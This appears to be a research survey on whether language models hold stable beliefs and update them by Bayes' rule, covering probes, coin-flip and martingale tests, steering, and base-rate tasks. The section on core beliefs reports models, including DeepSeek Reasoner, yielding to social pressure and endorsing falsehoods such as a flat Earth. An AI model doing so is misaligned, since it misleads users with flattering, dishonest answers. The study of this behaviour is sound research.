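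Differences of scale don't explain everything in the study by Pal and colleagues, because the search and user-challenge tests checked only whether the models' behaviour followed the order of their confidence. An unusual threshold wouldn't have counted against a model. The weaker agreement may have come from using mostly older or smaller models than the best ones in Smolin and Wilder's later study. The tasks also differed. Every prompt in Smolin and Wilder's study contained a full description of the case and asked for reasoning, whereas some of Pal and colleagues' confidence questions required a one-letter answer from memory. Without results from the same models on the same tasks, we can't tell how much of the gap newer models have closed.

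Results from other tasks are mixed. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), beliefs inferred from five models' actions had a correlation of 0.76 with their stated beliefs (rank correlation 0.55). In a small pilot, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet play money on their answers, and answers backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time. Stated confidence and behaviour diverged much more in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), where models faced questions that nobody could answer from the material supplied. Adding more of this material made them 48 percentage points more likely to commit to an answer, but moved their stated probabilities only about 3 points further from 50%. A sharp threshold for committing can turn a small change in belief into a large change in behaviour. Alternatively, the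 extra material may have lowered the threshold without affecting the belief.

### Stability within a conversation

Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model at one moment and don't cover how stable its beliefs must be over time. Beliefs should change with new evidence, but a belief that shifted for no reason would do little to help predict what the model will do next.

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly chose one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions from another model trying to guess it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had chosen. The original conversation continued without that question, so the choice never appeared there.

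The target changed at least once in almost every game. With numbers, GPT-4o's target changed on 43% of turns and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on every turn. With objects, the rates were 23% and 12%. A model's replies can be true of both the old target and the new one, so the user may never notice the change. Reasoning made changes less frequent for some models and more frequent for others. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its distribution over the items close to the initial one cut its rate of change from 37% to 14%. Even so, its target still changed at least once in 95% of games.

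These results concern a choice the model was supposed to make, rather than a belief about the world. The model may never have settled on an item. If it gives all ten numbers nearly equal probability, a slight change in the text can alter which one is most likely. Its knowledge that Paris is in France is more firmly grounded, because training stored it in the weights.

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose facts with that firmer basis, including that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round and that the Moon landings happened. They define a "core belief" as a commitment that so many others depend on that a person will normally keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. Their script applied 20 kinds of pressure in one conversation but offered no evidence against the facts. Some messages appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model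 trained on text can't really know anything, then used whatever the model had conceded to attack the fact.

All eight models from October 2025 and all eight from February 2026 eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgment on at least one path. Some newer models resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked on older ones but yielded to the arguments about knowledge. A reasoner following Bayes' rule would hardly change its credence that the Earth is round because a user asked for trust.

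The test sets a high bar for stability, since a model counts as giving way at a given point if it did so in just one of five runs. The researchers didn't test people or less central facts in the same way, so the results don't show whether models protect central facts less than people do, or more than they protect trivial ones. Sokol and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may have been playing along without saying so. Researchers could check this by following the concession with decisions that depend on the fact, such as planning a flight route. If the model still planned for a round Earth, its statement would be a poor guide to its belief.

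### The weights, the conversation or the persona

If a model calls the Earth round in one conversation and flat in another, whether any single thing has contradicted itself depends on what holds the belief. The belief might belong to the weights, which are the same in both conversations. It might belong to the instance, meaning the weights together with the text of one conversation, or to a persona that the model adopts in many conversations.

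Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case, without asking for a probability, and then sampled five probabilities after each piece. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The model's belief was therefore partly formed during the reasoning, and two instances given the same patient could end up with different credences.

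The weights still mattered, since a model's answers after one piece of reasoning helped predict its decisions after another about the same case. These predictions were usually less accurate than those based on answers given after the same reasoning as the decision. For some purposes we can therefore speak of what the model believes, and for others only of what it believes in a particular conversation.

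In one of Sokol and colleagues' conversations, a user asked DeepSeek Reasoner to be vulnerable and stop hiding behind its training data, and it replied that the Earth is flat. The conversation might have created a character with that belief, even if the same weights would give the usual answer in a new conversation. Smolin and Wilder did not compare personas, but researchers could use their method to do so by giving two personas the same cases and the same 16 prompts. If one hidden number per case predicted both personas' answers, researchers would not have to attribute separate beliefs to them. If predicting the answers required a different number for each persona, and that number stayed the same across conversations, it would be more plausible to attribute the beliefs to the personas than to the model as a whole.

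## Does a network perform Bayesian inference internally when it reads a prompt?

A language model's predictions change as it reads a prompt, although its weights stay the same. If the prompt is "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that the network combines a prior learned in training with evidence from the examples about what kind of text it is reading. If so, a model may update by Bayes' rule whenever it predicts a token, even if the probabilities it states when asked don't follow that rule.

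### Why predicting text should involve a posterior

The theory in Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, starts from the assumption that every training document comes from a hidden source. Biographies and recipes, for example, move from one word to the next in different ways. Let p(θ) be the share of documents that come from source θ, x the text so far and y the next token. The text doesn't reveal θ directly, so the probability of y is an average over the sources:

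$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_\theta p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid x),\qquad p(\theta\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(x\mid\theta')\,p(\theta')}$$

The weights p(θ | x) are the posterior over sources. The training loss is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is lowest when the model's prediction equals p(y | x). A network that reached this minimum would give the same probabilities as a reasoner who updated on the text by Bayes' rule and then averaged the sources' predictions with these weights.

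Suppose the training data are sequences of coin flips. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the other half come from a coin that lands heads 25% of the time.

| Flips so far | Posterior for the 75% coin | Probability that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| H, H | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| H, H, T | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| H, H, H, H, H | 0.996 | 0.748 |

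After two heads, the odds in favour of the 75% coin are 9 to 1, so the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. A predictor that used only the frequency of heads so far would give 1. The ideal predictor never gives a probability above 0.75, because no training sequence came from a more biased coin.

A list of worked examples doesn't look like a training document. A biography, for instance, seldom jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a list of people and their nationalities might. Xie and colleagues model each source as a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. They prove that the network's most likely answer becomes the best one as examples accumulate, provided each example carries enough information about the source to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples. The prompt's probability under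 any wrong source, relative to the right one, then shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of examples. The proof assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's source was in it.

Researchers tested the theory by training small networks on about 10 million tokens from five artificial sources. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when all the training text came from one source, or when the prompts came from sources outside the original five. Reordering the same four examples could change accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Successive examples in this kind of text are not independent, so even an ideal predictor could respond to their order, and some of this variation may not be error.

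### Belief states in small networks

A network could match the ideal predictions without storing anything that resembles a posterior. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for a posterior in the activations of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers on HMMs they had designed, so they knew the correct posterior over the hidden states after every token. They call this posterior the belief state.

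One of their examples shows why a good predictor needs to track how likely each hidden state is. A process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit (0 or 1), and its hidden state is its position in that pattern. After "01", the next digit must be the random one, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. After "10", they are also equally likely, because either the 0 was the random digit and the next digit is 0, or the 0 was the fixed one and the next digit is 1. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being 1 in the second. A network that kept only its next-token prediction could not tell these two cases apart.

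To update a belief state, let η be the row of current credences in the hidden states, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, starting in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. After token x, the new credences are

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

This is Bayes' rule, except that the numerator also moves the credences forward to the next state. The denominator is the total probability of x.

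With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. For the process in the main experiment, the possible belief states form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activations to the correct points, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared on new inputs when they fitted the map to only 20% of the data. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

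In another process, many of the 36 belief states implied the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations of these states followed the distances between the belief states (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore stored distinctions that did not affect the next-token prediction. The researchers could recover these belief states only by combining the activations from all layers.

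As with the probes of language models, a successful linear map shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the network uses it. Shai and colleagues say they did not look for a circuit that performs the update.

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, compared small networks' predictions with exact posteriors and then removed parts of the networks. In one task, each sequence used a new random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, too many for the network to have memorized. After 15 input–output pairs, a new input has five possible outputs, each with probability 1/5. A transformer with 2.7 million parameters matched the correct uncertainty, measured as entropy, to within 0.003 bits on average.

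This task can be solved simply, though, by ruling out every output already seen and treating the rest as equally likely. The HMM task is a better test of Bayesian updating, because the network must weigh evidence that makes some states more likely without ruling out the others. Each sequence came from a new HMM, whose rules were in the prompt. The average error was 0.00008 bits at 20 steps, the length used in training, and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. The error did not jump suddenly after step 20, so the network had learned something more general than a calculation for 20 steps.

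Agarwal and colleagues also trained other kinds of network with the same loss. Mamba and the LSTM are recurrent networks, which compress what they have read into a running summary. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) has neither recurrence nor attention, the operation a transformer uses to look back at earlier tokens. The last column shows accuracy at recalling which symbol had been paired with another earlier in the sequence.

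| Network | Error on mappings (bits) | Error on HMMs (bits) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The posterior minimizes the loss for all four, so the theoretical argument doesn't guarantee that a given network will find it. Results also varied between two transformers of almost the same size. The one in the table had an HMM error about 650 times that of the other, which was tuned for the task.

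In the transformer trained on mappings, the first layer gave each symbol a nearly separate direction. In later layers, attention narrowed to the outputs that were still possible. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. A companion paper, *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), gives a partly conjectural account of how training produces this structure. In this account, attention shifts toward earlier positions that help reduce the loss, while the information stored at those positions adapts to the predictions that use it.

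These experiments show that ordinary training can produce networks that compute accurate posteriors, and that the activations can represent them in a simple form, but they do not show that a large language model does the same when it reads English. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For natural language, they expect the belief state to have more dimensions than the network's activations, so a language model could store it only in compressed form. Agarwal and colleagues call it an open question whether the same structures arise in large models trained on natural text. Nobody can write down the correct posterior for a page of ordinary prose, so researchers can't directly repeat these comparisons on natural text.

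### Prompting and steering as changes to one belief

Researchers can still test whether a language model's behaviour follows the form of Bayes' rule. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) did so mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. They filled its prompt with up to 128 yes-or-no answers that a character such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist would give, and measured the probability that the model would answer the next question in character. They also steered the model as Kumaran and colleagues did, by adding to its activations a vector computed from two contrasting sets of prompts, here multiplied by a strength m.

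Bayes' rule has a simple form in log odds. The posterior log odds of a hypothesis are its prior log odds plus the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so independent pieces of evidence add up. Bigelow and colleagues treat the examples as evidence that the model should speak as the character, and steering as a change to the prior. With N examples, their formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{character})}{1-P(\text{character})}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

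Here b is the prior log odds without steering, a is the effect of steering, γ is the weight of the evidence, and α determines how quickly the effect of each further example shrinks. Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the probability of an in-character answer is 0.2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 36 and 88% with 64. The behaviour seems to change suddenly even though the log odds rise smoothly. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the model reaches 50% after 16 examples instead of 36.

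The researchers fitted the four constants for each character, then predicted the model's answers at steering strengths they had left out of the fit. The average correlation between predictions and results was 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed to reach 50%, with a correlation of 0.97.

This is good evidence that prompting and steering act on a common quantity, but weaker evidence that the quantity is a Bayesian credence. If the examples were independent, each would add the same amount to the log odds and α would be zero. In the formula, however, later examples count for less. With α = 0.5, the first four examples add as much as the next twelve. The researchers also fitted the prior as a constant and did not measure it separately. And because steering and examples both add to the log odds, these data can't show whether steering changes the prior or acts like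 extra evidence.

The formula describes averages over many prompts, for concepts with only two values, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In some other models, including Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The belief here is about which character is speaking, so the results fit the suggestion that a conversation can give a model a persona with its own opinions, but they don't show how the model updates its beliefs about the world.

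### Tests based on order and on the model's own predictions

If flips of one coin are the only evidence, their order shouldn't matter. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering of the same outcomes has the same probability. Bruno de Finetti proved that, under mild conditions, a predictor treats a sequence as exchangeable exactly when its predictions match those of a Bayesian with some prior over a hidden quantity θ, such as the coin's bias. This Bayesian treats the observations as independent once θ is known. Researchers can therefore test whether a model predicts like such a Bayesian, without knowing its prior, by checking whether reordering the outcomes changes the probability it assigns to the sequence.

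Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. Given the first n observations z₁, …, zₙ, the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one:

$$P(Z_{n+1}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)=P(Z_{n+k}=z\mid z_1,\dots,z_n)\quad\text{for every }k\ge 1$$

In the two-coin example, the probability of heads on the second flip, after a first head, is 0.625. The probability of heads on the third flip is 0.70 if the second is heads and 0.50 if it is tails. If the second flip is unseen, the prediction for the third is the weighted average, 0.625 × 0.70 + 0.375 × 0.50 = 0.625, the same as for the second. A predictor that samples the second flip from its own probabilities learns nothing about the coin, so its forecast should not change on average.

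Falck and colleagues use a clinical trial to show why this matters in practice. Suppose a company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50, to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's predictions drift as it generates patients, its estimate of the treatment's effect will depend on how many it has generated and in what order.

The researchers gave Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several GPT models up to GPT-4 the results of 50 coin flips and had them generate 25 or 100 more. With 25, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference, though GPT-4 often did not. Models fell outside the range more often with 100. The researchers also found departures from Bayesian behavior with numbers drawn from a bell curve and with short descriptions of patients. They conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning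 is Bayesian.

The failures over 100 flips are weaker evidence than those over 25, because small lapses accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it will go wrong at least once in 22% of 25-flip sequences and 63% of 100-flip sequences. Falck and colleagues make this point and therefore concentrate on short sequences. Their conclusion applies only to data whose order is irrelevant. A Bayesian who thought someone might swap the coin would give recent flips more weight and could fail both tests without making a mistake. Order matters in most documents, so a model trained on them may have learned to expect such changes.

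### What goes wrong with coin flips

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, attribute models' errors more to their priors than to how they update. They used 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" to compare the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" in open models with up to 12 billion parameters. All the models favoured heads. Base models generally gave heads a probability of 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different bias, and instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Including flip results in the prompt improved predictions more than stating the bias did. Three flips helped noticeably, but even 100 did not bring the predictions fully into line with the coin's bias.

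To examine the updating, the researchers showed the models 100 flips from a coin whose probability of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. They described each model's predictions with a running count of heads, α, and tails, β. At each flip, the older counts shrink by a factor γ before the new result enters:

$$\alpha\leftarrow\gamma\alpha+[\text{heads}],\qquad \beta\leftarrow\gamma\beta+[\text{tails}],\qquad P(\text{heads})=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

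Each bracket equals 1 if the flip had that result and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, this is exact Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias, and the starting values of α and β represent the prior. The best-fitting γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.31 for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

Gupta and colleagues call this a slight discount and attribute most of the models' errors to poor priors. That description fits the first few predictions better than the later ones. With γ = 0.47, a flip five steps back has about 2% of the weight of the latest one. The prior's influence shrinks just as fast, so it can't explain errors that remain after dozens of flips. Some discounting was appropriate because the coin did change, but a reasoner who expected one change in 100 flips would give much more weight to a flip five steps back.

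The same formula shows that a predictor can pass the martingale test without being Bayesian about a fixed coin. Let α and β both start at 1, and let γ = 0.5. The probability of heads is then 0.375 after heads then tails, and 0.625 after tails then heads. Exact updating gives 0.5 in both cases, so the formula gives old evidence far too little weight. It still passes the martingale test because the forecast never drifts on average. For example, the first flip moves it from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability.

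A later benchmark, *BayesBench* (2026), also found errors that a bad prior alone doesn't explain. Models saw 100 coin flips one at a time and predicted the next one each time. With a uniform prior, the exact probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (1 + h)/(2 + t). The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models separated coins of different bias more clearly. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. The wording of the task may contribute to these extremes. Post-training can sharpen token probabilities, so when the prompt asks for a prediction, those probabilities may partly reflect which answer the model will choose.

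### The price of caring about order

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models respond to irrelevant changes in order and ask how much this costs. If b is the exact Bayesian prediction and q is the model's, the model's expected extra logarithmic loss is KL(b‖q). Let q_g be the prediction when the examples appear in order g, and let q̄ be the average prediction over orders. Then

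$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q_g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0$$

J is the extra loss from using the prediction for a single order instead of the average over orders. In the example with γ = 0.5, the model predicts 0.375 for one order and 0.625 for the other, while the correct answer is 0.5. Each prediction adds 0.047 bits of loss, but their average is correct, so all of the added loss comes from sensitivity to order.

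In their tests, Qwen2.5 models read 256 random symbols and predicted the next one. With two possible symbols, the extra loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. A forecaster would lose about 0.020 bits by giving a probability of 0.58 to an event whose exact probability is 0.50. With four symbols, the extra loss was 0.039 bits for the smaller model and 0.022 for the larger. In a harder task, the 7-billion-parameter model had to infer the relation between pairs of numbers, and its loss fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100.

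After 256 symbols, the Bayesian prediction is almost identical to the frequency of each symbol so far, so a small loss there could come from accurate counting. Chlon and colleagues therefore also compared the models with plain frequencies on short sequences, where the Bayesian and frequency predictions differ most. The models were closer to the Bayesian prediction and, unlike plain frequencies, gave some probability to symbols that hadn't appeared yet. But adding one imaginary observation of each symbol to the counts would do this too, and for a coin it gives exactly the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior. We therefore can't tell from behaviour on such tasks whether a network represents a posterior over biases or only a smoothed count.

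Averaging over orders, the "in expectation" of the title, never increases the expected loss of any predictor, Bayesian or not, because J cannot be negative. The evidence for Bayesian inference is therefore how little loss remains after averaging, not the improvement itself. A user normally gets the prediction for one order, whose expected loss includes J.

### Drift in ordinary questions and its repair

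In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, a more typical use of a language model than coin flips. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B to answer the same question many times in one reply, such as C, A, C, C, and recorded the probability the model gave each option before each answer. A model's own answers contain no new information about the question, so its probabilities should not shift on average.

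In their main example, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it, so settling doesn't show that the model has become Bayesian. The settled probabilities can also be less accurate. On CommonsenseQA, they gave the right answer on 50% of questions, compared with 78% when the researchers asked the model directly. The instruction may be partly responsible, since it included a sample list of varied answers that might have led the model to write a plausible-looking list instead of its best answers.

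Kim and colleagues tried two repairs. They sampled up to five answers separately and put them in the prompt as "seeds", which shortened the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%. They also fine-tuned the models so that early predictions matched the average of later ones. This greatly reduced the drift, and the two repairs worked best together. The ECE for Llama shows what happened to calibration:

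| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, one seed | 0.123 | 0.194 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Fine-tuning with five seeds reduced expected calibration error (ECE) on all three datasets and kept accuracy within about a percentage point of that from asking the question directly. The other methods made calibration worse on at least one dataset. The fine-tuning relies only on the model's own later predictions, not on known correct answers, so it can make a wrong belief more stable.

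### The sense in which in-context learning is Bayesian

There is good evidence that small networks trained on artificial processes perform Bayesian inference in the sense of storing a posterior and updating it, but this is unproven for large language models. Another definition requires a model's predictions for data like coin flips to always match those of a reasoner with a fixed prior, regardless of the order of the data. The models tested so far don't meet this definition, and even Chlon and colleagues, who defend a Bayesian account, don't claim that they do.

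Bayes' rule still approximately describes how predictions change with examples. It explains why evidence accumulates, why an unlikely behaviour needs more examples to appear, and why a model can identify a task without any change to its weights. But the descriptions that fit best include corrections that don't come from Bayes' rule, such as old coin flips gradually losing weight and later examples having less effect. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Bayesian models can help us understand a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, partly because its deviations are informative.

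In the argument from Xie and colleagues, the posterior is over sources of documents, so even an ideal predictor continues a document as its source would. If a prompt reads like a forum where people exaggerate medical risks, the best prediction of the next number is an exaggerated one. A model could therefore infer the source correctly and still write the wrong probability that a patient is ill.

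## How do models depart from Bayes' rule when evidence arrives, and does reasoning correct it?

A model may infer the source of a text well and still misjudge evidence when asked for a probability. Researchers use two tests of a model's stated updates, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. In the first, they fix the prior and likelihoods in advance and compare the model's answer with the exact posterior. In the second, they ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods and check whether its posterior follows from them by Bayes' rule.

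### An exact posterior and an implied one

Filbry and colleagues get an exact reference by inventing proteins. One example has four, all equally likely at first, and an instrument reads an attribute called the Helix-Torsion Index as −1.466. In each protein the index follows a bell curve with a stated mean μ and variance σ², so the likelihood of a reading y is

$$p(y\mid\text{protein})=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\;e^{-(y-\mu)^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

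For a protein called Xylocorein (μ = −0.784, σ² = 0.430), this gives a likelihood of 0.354. The likelihood is 0.012 for Nebulase (μ = 0.943, σ² = 0.808) and practically zero for the other two proteins. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for Xylocorein is 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. With its reasoning mode off, the open model Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 for Xylocorein and 0.357 for Nebulase. It chose the right protein and correctly ruled out the other two, but it gave Xylocorein odds of less than 2 to 1 over Nebulase when the reading supports 29 to 1.

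Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use the model's own numbers instead. They ask for the probability of an outcome X, the probability of some evidence E if X is true and if it is false, and the probability of X given E. Take X to be that two people will close a deal, and E that the buyer asks about delivery dates. If a model gives X a prior of 0.3 and says that E has a probability of 0.8 with a deal and 0.4 without one, its posterior should be

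$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.4\times0.7}\approx0.46$$

A model that then outputs 0.70 is inconsistent, whether or not the deal goes through. Because the test doesn't depend on the outcome, it can be used on moral questions and other subjects with no answer key. But it can't show which number is wrong. The 0.70 might be a good estimate, with the error in the likelihoods the model gave.

### The right direction and the wrong size

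Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, ran the self-consistency test on base models from five families, using token probabilities throughout. For a pair of hypotheses c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they calculated

$$\Delta_{\text{expected}}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)},\qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}}=\ln\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\ln\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}$$

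Under Bayes' rule the two are equal. Imran and colleagues compared them in 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation, and called the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It was 0.48 for a GPT-2 model with 0.14 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion. Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.91 with the logarithm of model size. An earlier study by Fluri and colleagues found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect that the earlier study found no gain because it measured the size of the errors, which can penalize a model for being more confident.

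A correlation has the opposite weakness, because it ignores the size of the updates. A model that moved its log odds half as far as it should every time would still have a correlation of 1. In the results the researchers tabulate, the slope of observed against expected updates was between 0.30 and 0.48, where Bayes' rule requires 1. At these slopes, evidence that favours a hypothesis by 10 to 1 multiplies its odds by only two or three. Some of this shortfall may come from the measurement, because a sentence's likelihood depends on its wording as well as its content, and random error in the expected updates flattens the slope. Imran and colleagues did find smaller slopes where the evidence was less probable as text.

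Their results cover only base models with up to about 14 billion parameters. Later systems have made errors in both directions. In *BayesBench*, larger instruction-tuned models often updated too far on coin flips. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* found that reasoning models drew too much from each new result when searching for good candidates one experiment at a time. The researchers had expected that the models might instead rely too heavily on prior knowledge about the molecules.

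Departures from Bayes' rule can be measured by comparing how much a belief moves with how much uncertainty it removes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a credence p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For a Bayesian, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average. A credence that goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and back to 0.5 has a total movement of 0.32 but has removed no uncertainty. A Bayesian's credence can do this after a misleading result, but a reasoner whose credences do it regularly is reacting to noise.

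More recent models update in the right direction on realistic evidence, but the weights they give it are much less reliable. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models read up to 16 short pieces of scientific evidence one at a time. Every model, including Claude Opus 5, raised its credence on average after supporting evidence, lowered it after refuting evidence and changed it little after inconclusive evidence. On a scale where 1 means the evidence was weighted correctly, calibration ranged from 0.13 for a Qwen3 model without reasoning to 0.89 for IbisO, with the leading commercial models in between. Reasoning reduced the extra influence of early evidence by about half a decibel, which changes the odds by only about 12%.

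Models can also drift further from Bayes' rule as a sequence of evidence gets longer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* adapted the coefficient from Imran and colleagues to beliefs that a probe reads from the model's activations and to beliefs that the model writes out. In early rounds, the probed beliefs followed Bayes' rule much better than the written ones. Both then got worse, and the coefficient for the probed beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 in simple games and by the third turn in more complex ones.

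### Base rates in poker and in a hospital

People often show base-rate neglect, giving too little weight to how common each possibility was before the evidence arrived. Ilanyan and Jain found an extreme case in two-player poker (*Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*). They compared 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B with two references, one based only on the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%.

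The model's updates were also three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. The model changed its beliefs by roughly the same amount whether the opponent's action revealed a lot or almost nothing. Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, partly because the beliefs stayed slightly closer to the reference based only on the cards, but "inertia" is an odd word for updates that are several times too large.

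Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, concluded more favourably that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet combine base rates with evidence much as people do. In their task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what percentage of male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. The models' posteriors were close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods, about as close as those of 294 people who had done the same task.

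The design makes this weak evidence that the models use base rates. In at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. Under that estimate, whoever operated must be the doctor, so Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 100% whether the prior was 10% or 90%. A model that ignored the prior would have given the same answer. An activity that nurses and doctors both perform, but at different rates, would be a better test because the prior would change the answer.

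The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. When it stated the likelihoods first, all 210 of its posteriors were 100%. When it stated them last, the median posterior was 95%. Its likelihoods implied a posterior of 100% in both cases, so stating them first seems to have prompted a calculation that Claude did not otherwise complete. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people showed a smaller one.

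The poker and hospital results don't show whether language models generally neglect base rates, because the two tasks differ in nearly everything that could affect the result, including the models, the number of hypotheses and the strength of the evidence. In the hospital task, one observation is enough to determine the answer, whereas a poker player must start from the frequencies of many possible hands and adjust them after each ambiguous action.

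### From the hidden cause to the prediction

Most uses of a belief require a further step, such as prediction. A shop, for example, infers a customer's type to predict what that person will like. *BayesBench* tests both inference and prediction with film ratings. It uses four types of viewer from a real dataset and replaces the films' titles and genres with anonymous labels. Each model received every type's average rating for each film, then 50 ratings from a new viewer. The model had to infer the viewer's type and predict the rating of one more film.

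The researchers compared the answers with exact posteriors using total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, scaled here from 0 (identical) to 100.

| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
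| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models came closest to the correct posterior over types, but their distributions over the next rating were much further from the reference than those of the smallest models. If models used what they had inferred about the viewer to predict the next rating, we would expect those with more accurate posteriors to also come closer to the reference.

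Part of the second column may reflect overconfidence about the rating rather than a failure to use the type. The models saw only average ratings, while the reference used the full distribution for each type. If the correct probabilities for one to five stars are 10%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 20%, a model that assigns 100% to four stars has picked the most likely rating, but its distance from the reference is 60. Larger models that put all their probability on one rating would therefore look worse on this measure even if their best guess had improved.

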